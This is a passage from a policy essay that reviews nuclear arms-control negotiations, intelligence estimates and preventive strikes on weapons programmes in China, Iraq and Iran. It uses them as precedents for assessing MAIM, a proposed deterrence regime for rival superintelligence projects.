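The talks stalled over underground tests. New American data suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists in Geneva had thought. American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the site of any suspicious tremor, but Soviet officials regarded inspectors as spies. In April 1959 President Eisenhower offered to ban only atmospheric tests, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused. A broader compromise looked possible in early 1960, but in May Soviet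 forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that might have settled the matter collapsed.

The moratorium lasted almost three years. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing. It carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. In an unverified pause, a country that secretly prepares to resume can gain months on one that has let its preparations lapse.

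Thirteen months after the moratorium ended, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. The United States then had about 25,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300, and only a few dozen missiles on Soviet soil could reach American cities. Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba's communist government, but missiles on the island would also narrow the gap quickly. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade while his advisers debated an invasion. After a week of public confrontation, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey.

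During the crisis, urgent messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. That month Kennedy also announced new test-ban talks and promised that America would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. The negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished ten days later.

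Their treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It included no inspections, because each country could detect most such tests with its own instruments. The Soviet Union had offered two or three on-site inspections a year, and the Americans had lowered their demand to seven. Once the negotiators left out underground tests, they no longer had to agree on a number.

In 1963 Khrushchev accepted something close to what he had turned down in 1959. The United States was still far ahead in nuclear weapons, so a shift in the balance cannot explain why he changed his position. The Cuban crisis had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China made an understanding with Washington more attractive. The two governments also reached agreement quickly by leaving out the hardest part, a ban on underground tests. The United States carried out about two-thirds of all its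 nuclear tests after signing the treaty, nearly all of them underground.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb. Ireland proposed an international agreement to prevent this in 1958. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and in October 1964 China tested its first bomb. The Americans and the Soviets put forward rival draft treaties in August and September 1965.

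The main obstacle was West Germany. American officials had suggested a nuclear-armed NATO fleet with crews from several countries, and the Soviet Union would not sign anything that let Germans share control of nuclear weapons. Washington eventually dropped the proposal. In August 1967 the two powers presented identical draft treaties with the article on inspections left blank, because America's European allies wanted to keep their own regional inspectors. Negotiators agreed on the missing article in January 1968.

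Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In exchange they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. The nuclear powers did not have to admit inspectors or limit their own forces. The IAEA dates from 1957, and Summerscales describes it as a less powerful successor to the authority that the Acheson and Lilienthal committee had proposed.

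When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the United States had about 29,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 9,000. That difference mattered little to the bargain, because the treaty mainly restricted other countries. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, well below the number Kennedy feared, though alliances and the cost of building a bomb also helped limit the spread. The treaty is good evidence that rivals can cooperate to keep a dangerous technology from others, but much weaker evidence about whether they will limit themselves.

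### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

Limits on the superpowers' own arsenals came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In January 1967 President Johnson proposed to the Soviet government that both sides limit anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads. The Soviet Union was building one around Moscow. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued that each side would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles, so both would spend a great deal and end up no safer. That summer Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told Johnson he could not see what was wrong with defending people.

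The Soviet Union was also still behind. It had far fewer land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States, which had stopped at 1,054, but it was building fast. Ferguson argues that Soviet leaders did not feel ready to discuss limits until they had caught up, and the dates support him. Moscow agreed to talks in the summer of 1968, when it was getting close, and they opened in Helsinki in November 1969, at about the time it drew level in land-based missiles. The delay was partly due to other events. Johnson postponed the talks after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, and the new Nixon administration then spent months reviewing its policy.

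By the time the talks opened, both countries had missile submarines at sea and neither could expect to escape retaliation. The negotiators still argued for a year and a half over what to limit. The Soviets wanted to limit defences first and to count American aircraft based in Europe. The Americans wanted to limit defensive and offensive weapons together and leave those aircraft out. In May 1971 they settled on a permanent treaty for defences and a temporary freeze for offensive missiles.

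Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed both documents in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty let each country defend two sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The five-year freeze held American land-based launchers at 1,054 and Soviet ones at about 1,600, and also capped missile submarines. The Americans accepted the lower number partly because their missiles were more advanced and they had more bombers, which the freeze left out.

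Each side verified all this with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. A joint commission handled complaints. Satellite verification worked because silos, submarines under construction and large radars are visible from above. It also shaped the agreement, since satellite images showed launchers but not how many warheads each missile carried. From 1970 the United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. The freeze did not stop this, and the number of American strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

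### The time each agreement took

Inspections at missile bases came much later. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that in 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a category of missiles, and in 1991 Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which cut long-range weapons. Both treaties let each side inspect the other's missile bases. Negotiations had begun in 1981 for the INF Treaty and 1982 for START I, and they stopped for more than a year when the Soviet delegates walked out.

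The durations below are in years. The four dates for each treaty are the first serious proposal, the opening of talks, signature and entry into force.

| Agreement | Dates | Proposal to signature | Proposal to force | Talks to signature | Talks to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Jun 1946; Jun 1946; never; never | – | – | – | – |
| Partial test ban | May 1955; Oct 1958; Aug 1963; Oct 1963 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
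| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Oct 1958; Aug 1965; Jul 1968; Mar 1970 | 9.7 | 11.4 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty | Jan 1967; Nov 1969; May 1972; Oct 1972 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| INF Treaty | Nov 1981; Nov 1981; Dec 1987; Jun 1988 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| START I | May 1982; Jun 1982; Jul 1991; Dec 1994 | 9.2 | 12.6 | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| New START | Apr 2009; May 2009; Apr 2010; Feb 2011 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

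The six treaties that came into force took a median of about four years from the opening of talks to signature, and about seven and a half from the first serious proposal to entry into force. Deciding which proposal was the first serious one takes some judgement. For instance, counting the Non-Proliferation Treaty from the American draft of 1965 would shorten its total by nearly seven years.

These figures probably understate how long a new negotiation will take, because they leave out the failures. The Baruch Plan, the START II treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 1993, and the comprehensive test ban of 1996 never took effect.

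New START was by far the quickest to negotiate. It replaced START I, and its negotiators adapted definitions and inspection methods that had taken nine years to work out for that treaty. Washington and Moscow were also trying to improve relations at the time. The two treaties that first opened missile bases to inspectors took six and nine years of talks, while SALT I, which relied on satellites for verification, took two and a half. Inspections are unlikely to explain all of the difference, because the early 1980s were also among the most hostile years of the Cold War.

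How long the stalemate took to produce limits depends on when it began. SALT I came in 1972, almost 23 years after the first Soviet bomb. But Soviet forces could not be confident of surviving an American first strike until some time in the 1960s. If a stalemate requires that confidence, it had lasted less than ten years by the time of SALT I.

### Close calls along the way

In October 1960 an American radar station in Greenland registered the rising moon as a missile attack. In November 1961 the failure of a relay station in Colorado cut American commanders off from their early-warning stations, and they put bomber crews on alert. In May 1967 a solar storm disrupted the early-warning radars, and the Air Force suspected Soviet jamming until its space-weather forecasters explained the cause.

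The Cuban crisis brought several more near misses, some of them on 27 October 1962. That day a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. American destroyers also dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The next morning American radar operators briefly reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida, because a test tape was running while a satellite passed overhead.

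The world's survival does not show that waiting was safe. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each of the 23 years between the first Soviet test and SALT I, the chance of at least one war in that period would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. At 3% a year, it would have been about 50%. Nobody knows the true annual risk, but the world could have survived at either rate.

False alarms continued after the two sides agreed to limits. In 1979 American warning computers displayed a training exercise as a real attack, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

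### Did the balance make limits possible?

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that enemies have a common interest in avoiding a war neither wants, limiting its damage if it comes, and spending less to prepare for it. Forces that can survive a first strike serve this interest, because neither side has to shoot first for fear of losing them. The political scientist Robert Jervis later argued that once both sides could retaliate, having more weapons than the other brought almost no military benefit. If so, both governments should be willing to accept limits, since they would lose little by doing so.

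The ABM Treaty is the best evidence for this view. Two hostile governments agreed to leave nearly all their citizens without a defence against nuclear missiles, and they kept to the treaty for thirty years, with some disputes and one serious Soviet violation. This is hard to explain if each still hoped to win a nuclear war.

More recent historians and political scientists doubt that leaders ever felt so secure. John Maurer's *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), on Nixon's negotiations, argues that American officials wanted SALT partly to cap the number of Soviet missiles while America pulled ahead in technology. Brendan Green, in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), finds that American leaders did not believe the nuclear balance would remain stable on its own. They used arms control to steer the competition towards areas where the United States was strong, and spent heavily on more accurate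 missiles and on tracking Soviet submarines.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that second-strike forces can become vulnerable again. In 2006 they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and concluded that it would probably destroy every Russian weapon able to reach the United States. They assumed that Russian forces were not on alert and received no warning, and a leader would be reckless to rely on either assumption. But Russian planners could not ignore the risk, and a government that fears for its arsenal has reason to build more weapons.

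SALT I did not limit missiles with several warheads, which supports the sceptics. These missiles made a first strike more tempting, since one could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos. If stability had been the main aim, they should have been among the first weapons to be given up. The United States instead kept them, because it led in that technology, and gave up things it was unlikely to get anyway. It had no plans for more than 1,054 land-based missiles, and in August 1969 the Senate had split 50–50 over whether to stop the American missile-defence programme.

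Still, the two views are easier to combine than they sometimes appear. In 1946 American and Soviet leaders each believed that a bad agreement could be fatal. By 1972 both could survive a disappointing one, because neither would lose the ability to retaliate. This balance made it possible to sign, but it also let them go on competing in everything they had not limited, and both governments still tried to get an advantage from the agreement itself.

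### How the limits lapsed

In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, saying it needed defences against smaller hostile states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

That left New START. It allowed each country to deploy 1,550 strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and to carry out up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, while the limits were still in effect, and relations were too poor after Russia invaded Ukraine for inspections to resume. In 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty without withdrawing from it, as The Moscow Times' *US and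 Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* (2026) recounts. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer was partly meant to create time for negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). President Trump then rejected the offer and called for a better treaty. The day before, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that real arms control was impossible without China (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). The expiry left the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more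 than half a century, according to the Associated Press (2026).

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. If there was such a deal, the talks did not follow. In August, a source in the Russian foreign ministry told the newspaper Kommersant that there were no contacts with Washington on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Russia had promised to stay within the old limits as long as America did, according to the same article, and Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told the paper that he had no information that the United States had exceeded them. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should already have begun because they would take so long (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks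 Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They repeated the 1985 declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won. Their statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but sets no limits on the three countries' own forces. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* points out that it also has no deadline, no format for the talks and no commitment to a treaty.

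A treaty followed Reagan and Gorbachev's original declaration by about two years, but negotiators were already at work in Geneva when they made it. In 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin still disagree about who should be negotiating. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Beijing wants both countries to make large cuts before it accepts any limit.

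### What a stalemate contributed

A balance of forces has not been enough to produce an agreement, and a narrow agreement was possible without it. The United States and Russia can destroy each other today as surely as they could in 1972, yet no treaty limits either arsenal. The test ban was agreed when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Balance seems to have mattered most when the two powers wanted to limit their own main weapons. Before SALT I, the Soviet Union would not negotiate seriously until it had nearly caught up.

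A stalemate also did not create the wish to negotiate. In 1963 that wish came from fallout from nuclear tests and fear after the Cuban missile crisis, in the late 1960s from the cost of missile defences, and in 1985 from a new Soviet leader. Some of these pressures took years to appear, and nobody could have planned their timing.

The nuclear stalemate did give the two governments time to fail and try again. Talks broke down over a spy plane, an invasion and a walkout, and the moratorium collapsed, but they could resume negotiating after each setback. By the late 1960s, this was possible because submarines at sea could still retaliate, however badly the diplomacy was going. If one side could have ended the standoff within months, losing a single year might have been decisive.

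The stalemate also had only two parties that mattered. Washington and Moscow could ignore China's few weapons in 1972. By 2026 the American government was treating China's larger arsenal as a reason to let the last limits on Russia expire, even though the balance between the United States and Russia had hardly changed.

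## Has attacking a rival's weapons programme bought time for diplomacy?

MAIM relies on stopping a project rather than on retaliation, so its closest precedents are attempts to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM a form of preemption "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They published this in September 2025, three months after American bombers struck Iran's main nuclear sites and five months before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

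An attack can delay a weapons programme, but diplomats still have to use the delay. The attack may also make their job harder if the target decides it needs the weapon more than before, or moves its work where inspectors cannot reach it.

### China, 1960–64

Mao Zedong ordered a nuclear weapons programme in January 1955. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable, and his administration looked for ways to prevent it. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) traces those efforts through declassified files.

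In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, listed options for dealing with China's nuclear programme, including diplomatic pressure, a blockade, sabotage by commandos from Taiwan, air strikes and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. They considered open force unrealistic, but thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether it led to a wider war or a quick Chinese surrender. In July Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator on the test ban, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, and predicted that the bomb would make China more restrained.

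Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, finished a secret study of the options in April 1964. He estimated that an attack would "buy some time", perhaps four or five years. China would then probably rebuild underground, with stronger air defences. Destroying the known sites would take a great many bomber sorties, and there might be other sites the United States did not know about.

The CIA expected China's first bomb to use plutonium from a reactor it believed was at Baotou. The Baotou site was actually a fuel factory, and the bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which American analysts believed was behind schedule. A commando raid on Baotou, one of the ideas under study, would have left the Lanzhou plant running.

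Robert Johnson also doubted that a few Chinese bombs would change the balance of power in Asia, since American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that letting China test a bomb was better than an unprovoked attack. China tested one on 16 October.

The United States therefore gained no delay and adapted to the Chinese bomb instead. Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, thought that China's nuclear potential called for a new approach, and Burr and Richelson suggest that the test may have hastened the reconciliation between the two countries. Formal limits came much later, when China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992.

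Robert Johnson's study also raised a timing problem that applies to MAIM. He thought other governments might accept an attack if China was openly defying a worldwide arms control agreement, but he expected China to have the bomb before anyone could negotiate one. Supporters of MAIM hope that threats will lead to a treaty, so the first acts of sabotage would come before there was a treaty to justify them.

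### Iraq, 1981

Israel tried covert sabotage against Iraq's nuclear programme before bombing it. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a plant in La Seyne-sur-Mer, on France's Mediterranean coast, damaging reactor cores that France was about to send to Iraq. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, before it started running.

Many people still regard the raid as a success. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that it delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former American official, argued that a shorter delay was enough, because it left Saddam Hussein without a bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, and postwar sanctions and inspections then stopped him from getting one. Israeli specialists made a similar case in 1990, as American forces gathered in Saudi Arabia, in the Los Angeles Times article *'81 Israeli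 Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*.

Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the reactor would have given Iraq a bomb. Estimates of its yearly plutonium output ranged from one kilogram (the CIA) to eight (Israel), and even a very sophisticated bomb needs about five kilograms. French technicians worked at the site every day, and producing enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving heavy radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. France also supplied the fuel and could have cut it off.

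The raid may therefore have blocked a route to a weapon that was already unlikely to succeed, and it pushed Iraq towards another. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter, however, reports that Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. Both agree that Iraq's effort became secret after the raid.

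Without the French reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which was harder and slower. Khidhir Hamza, one of its nuclear scientists, said in 2003 that the staff grew from 400 people to 7,000. Hamza has changed his story on other points, so these numbers may be unreliable. Braut-Hegghammer describes the secret programme as grossly inefficient, but finds that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years after the raid. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reports that international inspectors were shocked by how much they had missed.

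In August 1981 the US State Department's intelligence branch called the raid a temporary setback that might have increased Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons. A later American assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), described the damage as significant but said Iraq's long-range ambitions had probably not changed.

Nobody used the delay to negotiate limits on Iraq's programme. The CIA (1981) concluded within a month that the raid had badly damaged Washington's ability to get Arabs and Israelis to negotiate. Iraq's programme ended because a coalition defeated Iraq in 1991 and the United Nations then forced it to accept inspectors. No coalition could defeat China or the United States and force them to accept inspectors.

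Syria, by contrast, is not known to have built another reactor after Israel bombed one there in 2007. One possible explanation, which Braut-Hegghammer suggests in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), is that a country just beginning a programme may find it too expensive to start again, especially if it depended on foreign suppliers. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild more quickly, and its scientists and officials have more reason to persist. She warns that an attack on a country as advanced as Iran could speed up its pursuit of a bomb.

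### Iran: Stuxnet and the nuclear deal

Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to raise that share to a few per cent for power stations or about 90% for bombs. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked the centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed their speed until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Neither the United States nor Israel has admitted making it, but David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that they had built it together.

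Estimates of the delay vary widely. In December 2010 David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, judged that the worm might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Sanger reported that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), considered the evidence of any serious setback inconclusive. Iran produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009, and she argued that the attack may even have helped Iran by making its engineers more careful.

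Even under the official estimate, the link between Stuxnet and the later diplomacy is weak. If the worm delayed Iran for two years from early 2010, the delay had ended by early 2012, before American and Iranian officials first met in secret in Oman. By November 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, more than twice as many as when the worm struck. It had also started enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. Iran had begun building Fordow before Stuxnet did its damage, so fear of bombing is a likelier reason for the site than the worm is.

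Stuxnet may also have helped by persuading Israel not to bomb Iran, which Sanger reported American officials hoped it would do. If it did, it kept talks possible even if it did little to slow Iran's programme. But sanctions that cut deeply into Iran's oil sales, the election of President Hassan Rouhani in June 2013, and American willingness to accept some enrichment did more to bring about an agreement.

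In November 2013 Iran reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, diluted or converted the uranium it had already enriched to 20%, stopped adding centrifuges and let inspectors visit its enrichment plants daily. In return it got limited relief from sanctions. The deal was meant to last six months, but negotiators extended it until they reached a full agreement in July 2015. The freeze gave them the time that sabotage was supposed to provide, and it let each side see that the other was keeping its word.

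Under the 2015 agreement, Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage, gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium, and agreed not to enrich above 3.67% for 15 years. The Obama administration estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months before the agreement. IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

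President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to break them in July 2019. The agreement held Iran back for about three and a half years after it took effect, longer than even the generous estimate of the delay caused by Stuxnet, and it failed because the United States changed its policy.

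Attacks continued as the agreement collapsed. In November 2020 assassins used a remote-controlled machine gun to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. Iran's parliament responded by passing a law that required more enrichment and limited inspections. In April 2021, days after talks to revive the agreement opened in Vienna, an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and announced within two days that it would enrich uranium to 60%, far above its previous levels. Iran may have wanted to do this anyway to gain leverage in the talks, but the attack gave it an occasion, and the talks later failed.

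### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. By the IAEA's usual measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors could still count it because they were visiting Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

The United States and Iran had held five rounds of talks in spring 2025 and had planned a sixth for 15 June (Ebrahim and Salem, 2026, *Trump confirms more talks with Iran as Tehran stands firm*). Israel attacked on 13 June, and American bombers struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's programme by only a few months. On 2 July a Pentagon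 spokesman put the delay at one to two years, probably closer to two. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

These estimates measured damage to the plants but left open what had happened to the uranium, which Iran could store in small canisters and move. Iran also stopped letting inspectors into the bombed sites. On 12 June it had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day. The Israeli attack prevented the visit, and inspectors still do not know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

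American and Iranian negotiators did not meet again until 6 February 2026, more than seven months after the strikes. That wait took up a large part of any delay the strikes had gained. A third round followed in Geneva on 26 February. Trump had gathered warships and aircraft in the region, and the pressure seems to have had some effect. Iran was considering sending half of its highly enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest, according to Reuters' *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative*. But Trump wanted Iran to stop enriching altogether, and Iranian state television said Iran would not.

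Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating the talks, reported "significant progress", and technical experts planned to meet in Vienna the following week, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. The heaviest fighting lasted into April.

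The talks might have failed without the attack, since the dispute over enrichment was as old as the programme. Iran could also have been negotiating only to delay. But the attacks in June 2025 and February 2026 both came when more talks were scheduled. A country will bargain under threat only if it expects bargaining to protect it, and Iran now has good reason to doubt that it will.

### Inspections and talks in November 2026

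Reports differ on whether the war is over. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says a June memorandum of understanding ended it, while The Business Times calls it an ongoing war in which talks on nuclear limits "never got off the ground". Iran says the war has not ended permanently.

In early November Qatar was mediating talks between the United States and Iran, which had made some progress but still faced major disagreements over the nuclear programme, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks progress, but nuclear disputes remain*. Vice President JD Vance had written to propose direct talks, but Iran's foreign minister saw no need to meet yet. On 12 November Trump announced that the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities.

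The next day the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. More than a year earlier, it had lost track of the 440.9 kilograms and about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. It had also seen regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan, where Iran is thought to keep its most enriched uranium. In September inspectors had visited only one nuclear facility, the Bushehr power station, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The same month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

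Losing track of the uranium does not prove that Iran is building a bomb. Grossi said in October that there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, a London-based Arabic newspaper. Iran is not known to have a bomb, so the faster pursuit that Braut-Hegghammer feared has not appeared so far. The attacks have probably gained more time than the few months in the first leaked estimate, but nobody can say how much more because the inspectors who could have checked are no longer there.

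Iran now argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. On 15 November its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war ended for good and the United States met Iran's conditions. Iranian officials accuse the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. An American offer of $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work added to their suspicions, and Grossi had to promise to protect confidential information.

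Iran had inspectors at its sites almost every day, and its enemies attacked anyway. This is a serious problem for MAIM, which expects owners of data centres to welcome inspectors in order to avoid attack. Rivals would have to promise not to attack as long as inspectors found nothing wrong, and that promise would have to survive changes of government and accusations of cheating.

### How far the comparison reaches

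In every case where a country bombed a nuclear programme, the attacker was militarily much stronger than its target. Iraq and Syria could do little in return. Iran did more harm by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which raised prices for consumers, and Vance blamed the war for Republican losses in the American elections of November 2026. But Iran could not threaten the survival of the United States.

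China in 1964 was the only future great power on the list, and the United States did not attack it, even though China did not yet have nuclear weapons and could not hit American cities. Attacking China today would be far riskier, and attacking American data centres would be just as dangerous for China. But President Johnson had reason to believe that he could tolerate a Chinese bomb. A leader who thought a rival's superintelligence would leave their own country defenceless might accept more danger than Johnson did.

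The 1994 crisis over North Korea was closer to a stalemate. The United States prepared to strike the reactor at Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and by October North Korea had agreed to freeze its plutonium production under inspection in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years before it collapsed in a dispute over secret uranium enrichment, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The threat of attack helped start talks, and the agreement gained time, but the United States never attacked and offered something in return.

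Stuxnet is the most encouraging precedent for MAIM's milder forms of sabotage, because covert cyberattacks would be less dangerous than bombing and Stuxnet did not start a war. But its effect was modest and hard to measure, and Iranian engineers kept the knowledge they already had. Researchers on a sabotaged AI project would also remember what they had learned, and copies of a trained model could survive elsewhere, although running it on a large scale would still take many chips.

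The nuclear cases were also one-sided, because Israel and the United States demanded that their targets give up a weapon while they kept their own. An AI agreement would limit both sides, which might make it easier for China or the United States to accept than the American demands were for Iran. But the saboteur would have to accept limits too, as Delaney pointed out. An attacker that already had the bomb gained no new weapon by delaying a rival's, whereas a country that shut down a rival's AI project for a year while continuing its own would gain a year's lead.

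## Could each side tell how close the other was?

American analysts in 1964 were wrong about which plant would supply the material for China's first bomb, and a raid on the plant they suspected would have achieved little. A country that wanted to stop a rival's superintelligence project would rely on the same kind of analysis, and would probably have less time to correct a mistake.

For a stalemate over AI to hold, each government needs to see roughly how far the other has got, and both need a similar idea of what would be dangerous. Each also needs to learn of a dangerous step by the other early enough to respond. Finally, each must believe that the other can do all this, because a government that thinks it can hide its project has no reason to hold back.

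### Counting missiles and measuring research

In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960, and by September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. They could count launchers from photographs because launch sites are large, take a long time to build and have only one use. Once both countries could retaliate, miscounting a few silos did not matter much.

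Some of AI development is just as visible. Satellites can photograph a giant data centre, and analysts can follow shipments of chips. But a better algorithm leaves no physical trace, and it can greatly increase what an existing data centre can do.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection to MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He thinks it is necessary to watch computing power, chips and data centres, but that they are unreliable signs of progress because new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much. His main example is the model R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending far less than American companies had on comparable models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

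R1 shows that analysts can miss a large gain in efficiency. It is weaker evidence that they would miss a country getting close to superintelligence, because R1 roughly matched an American model that was already public rather than putting China ahead. A bid for superintelligence would probably combine the more efficient methods with giant data centres.

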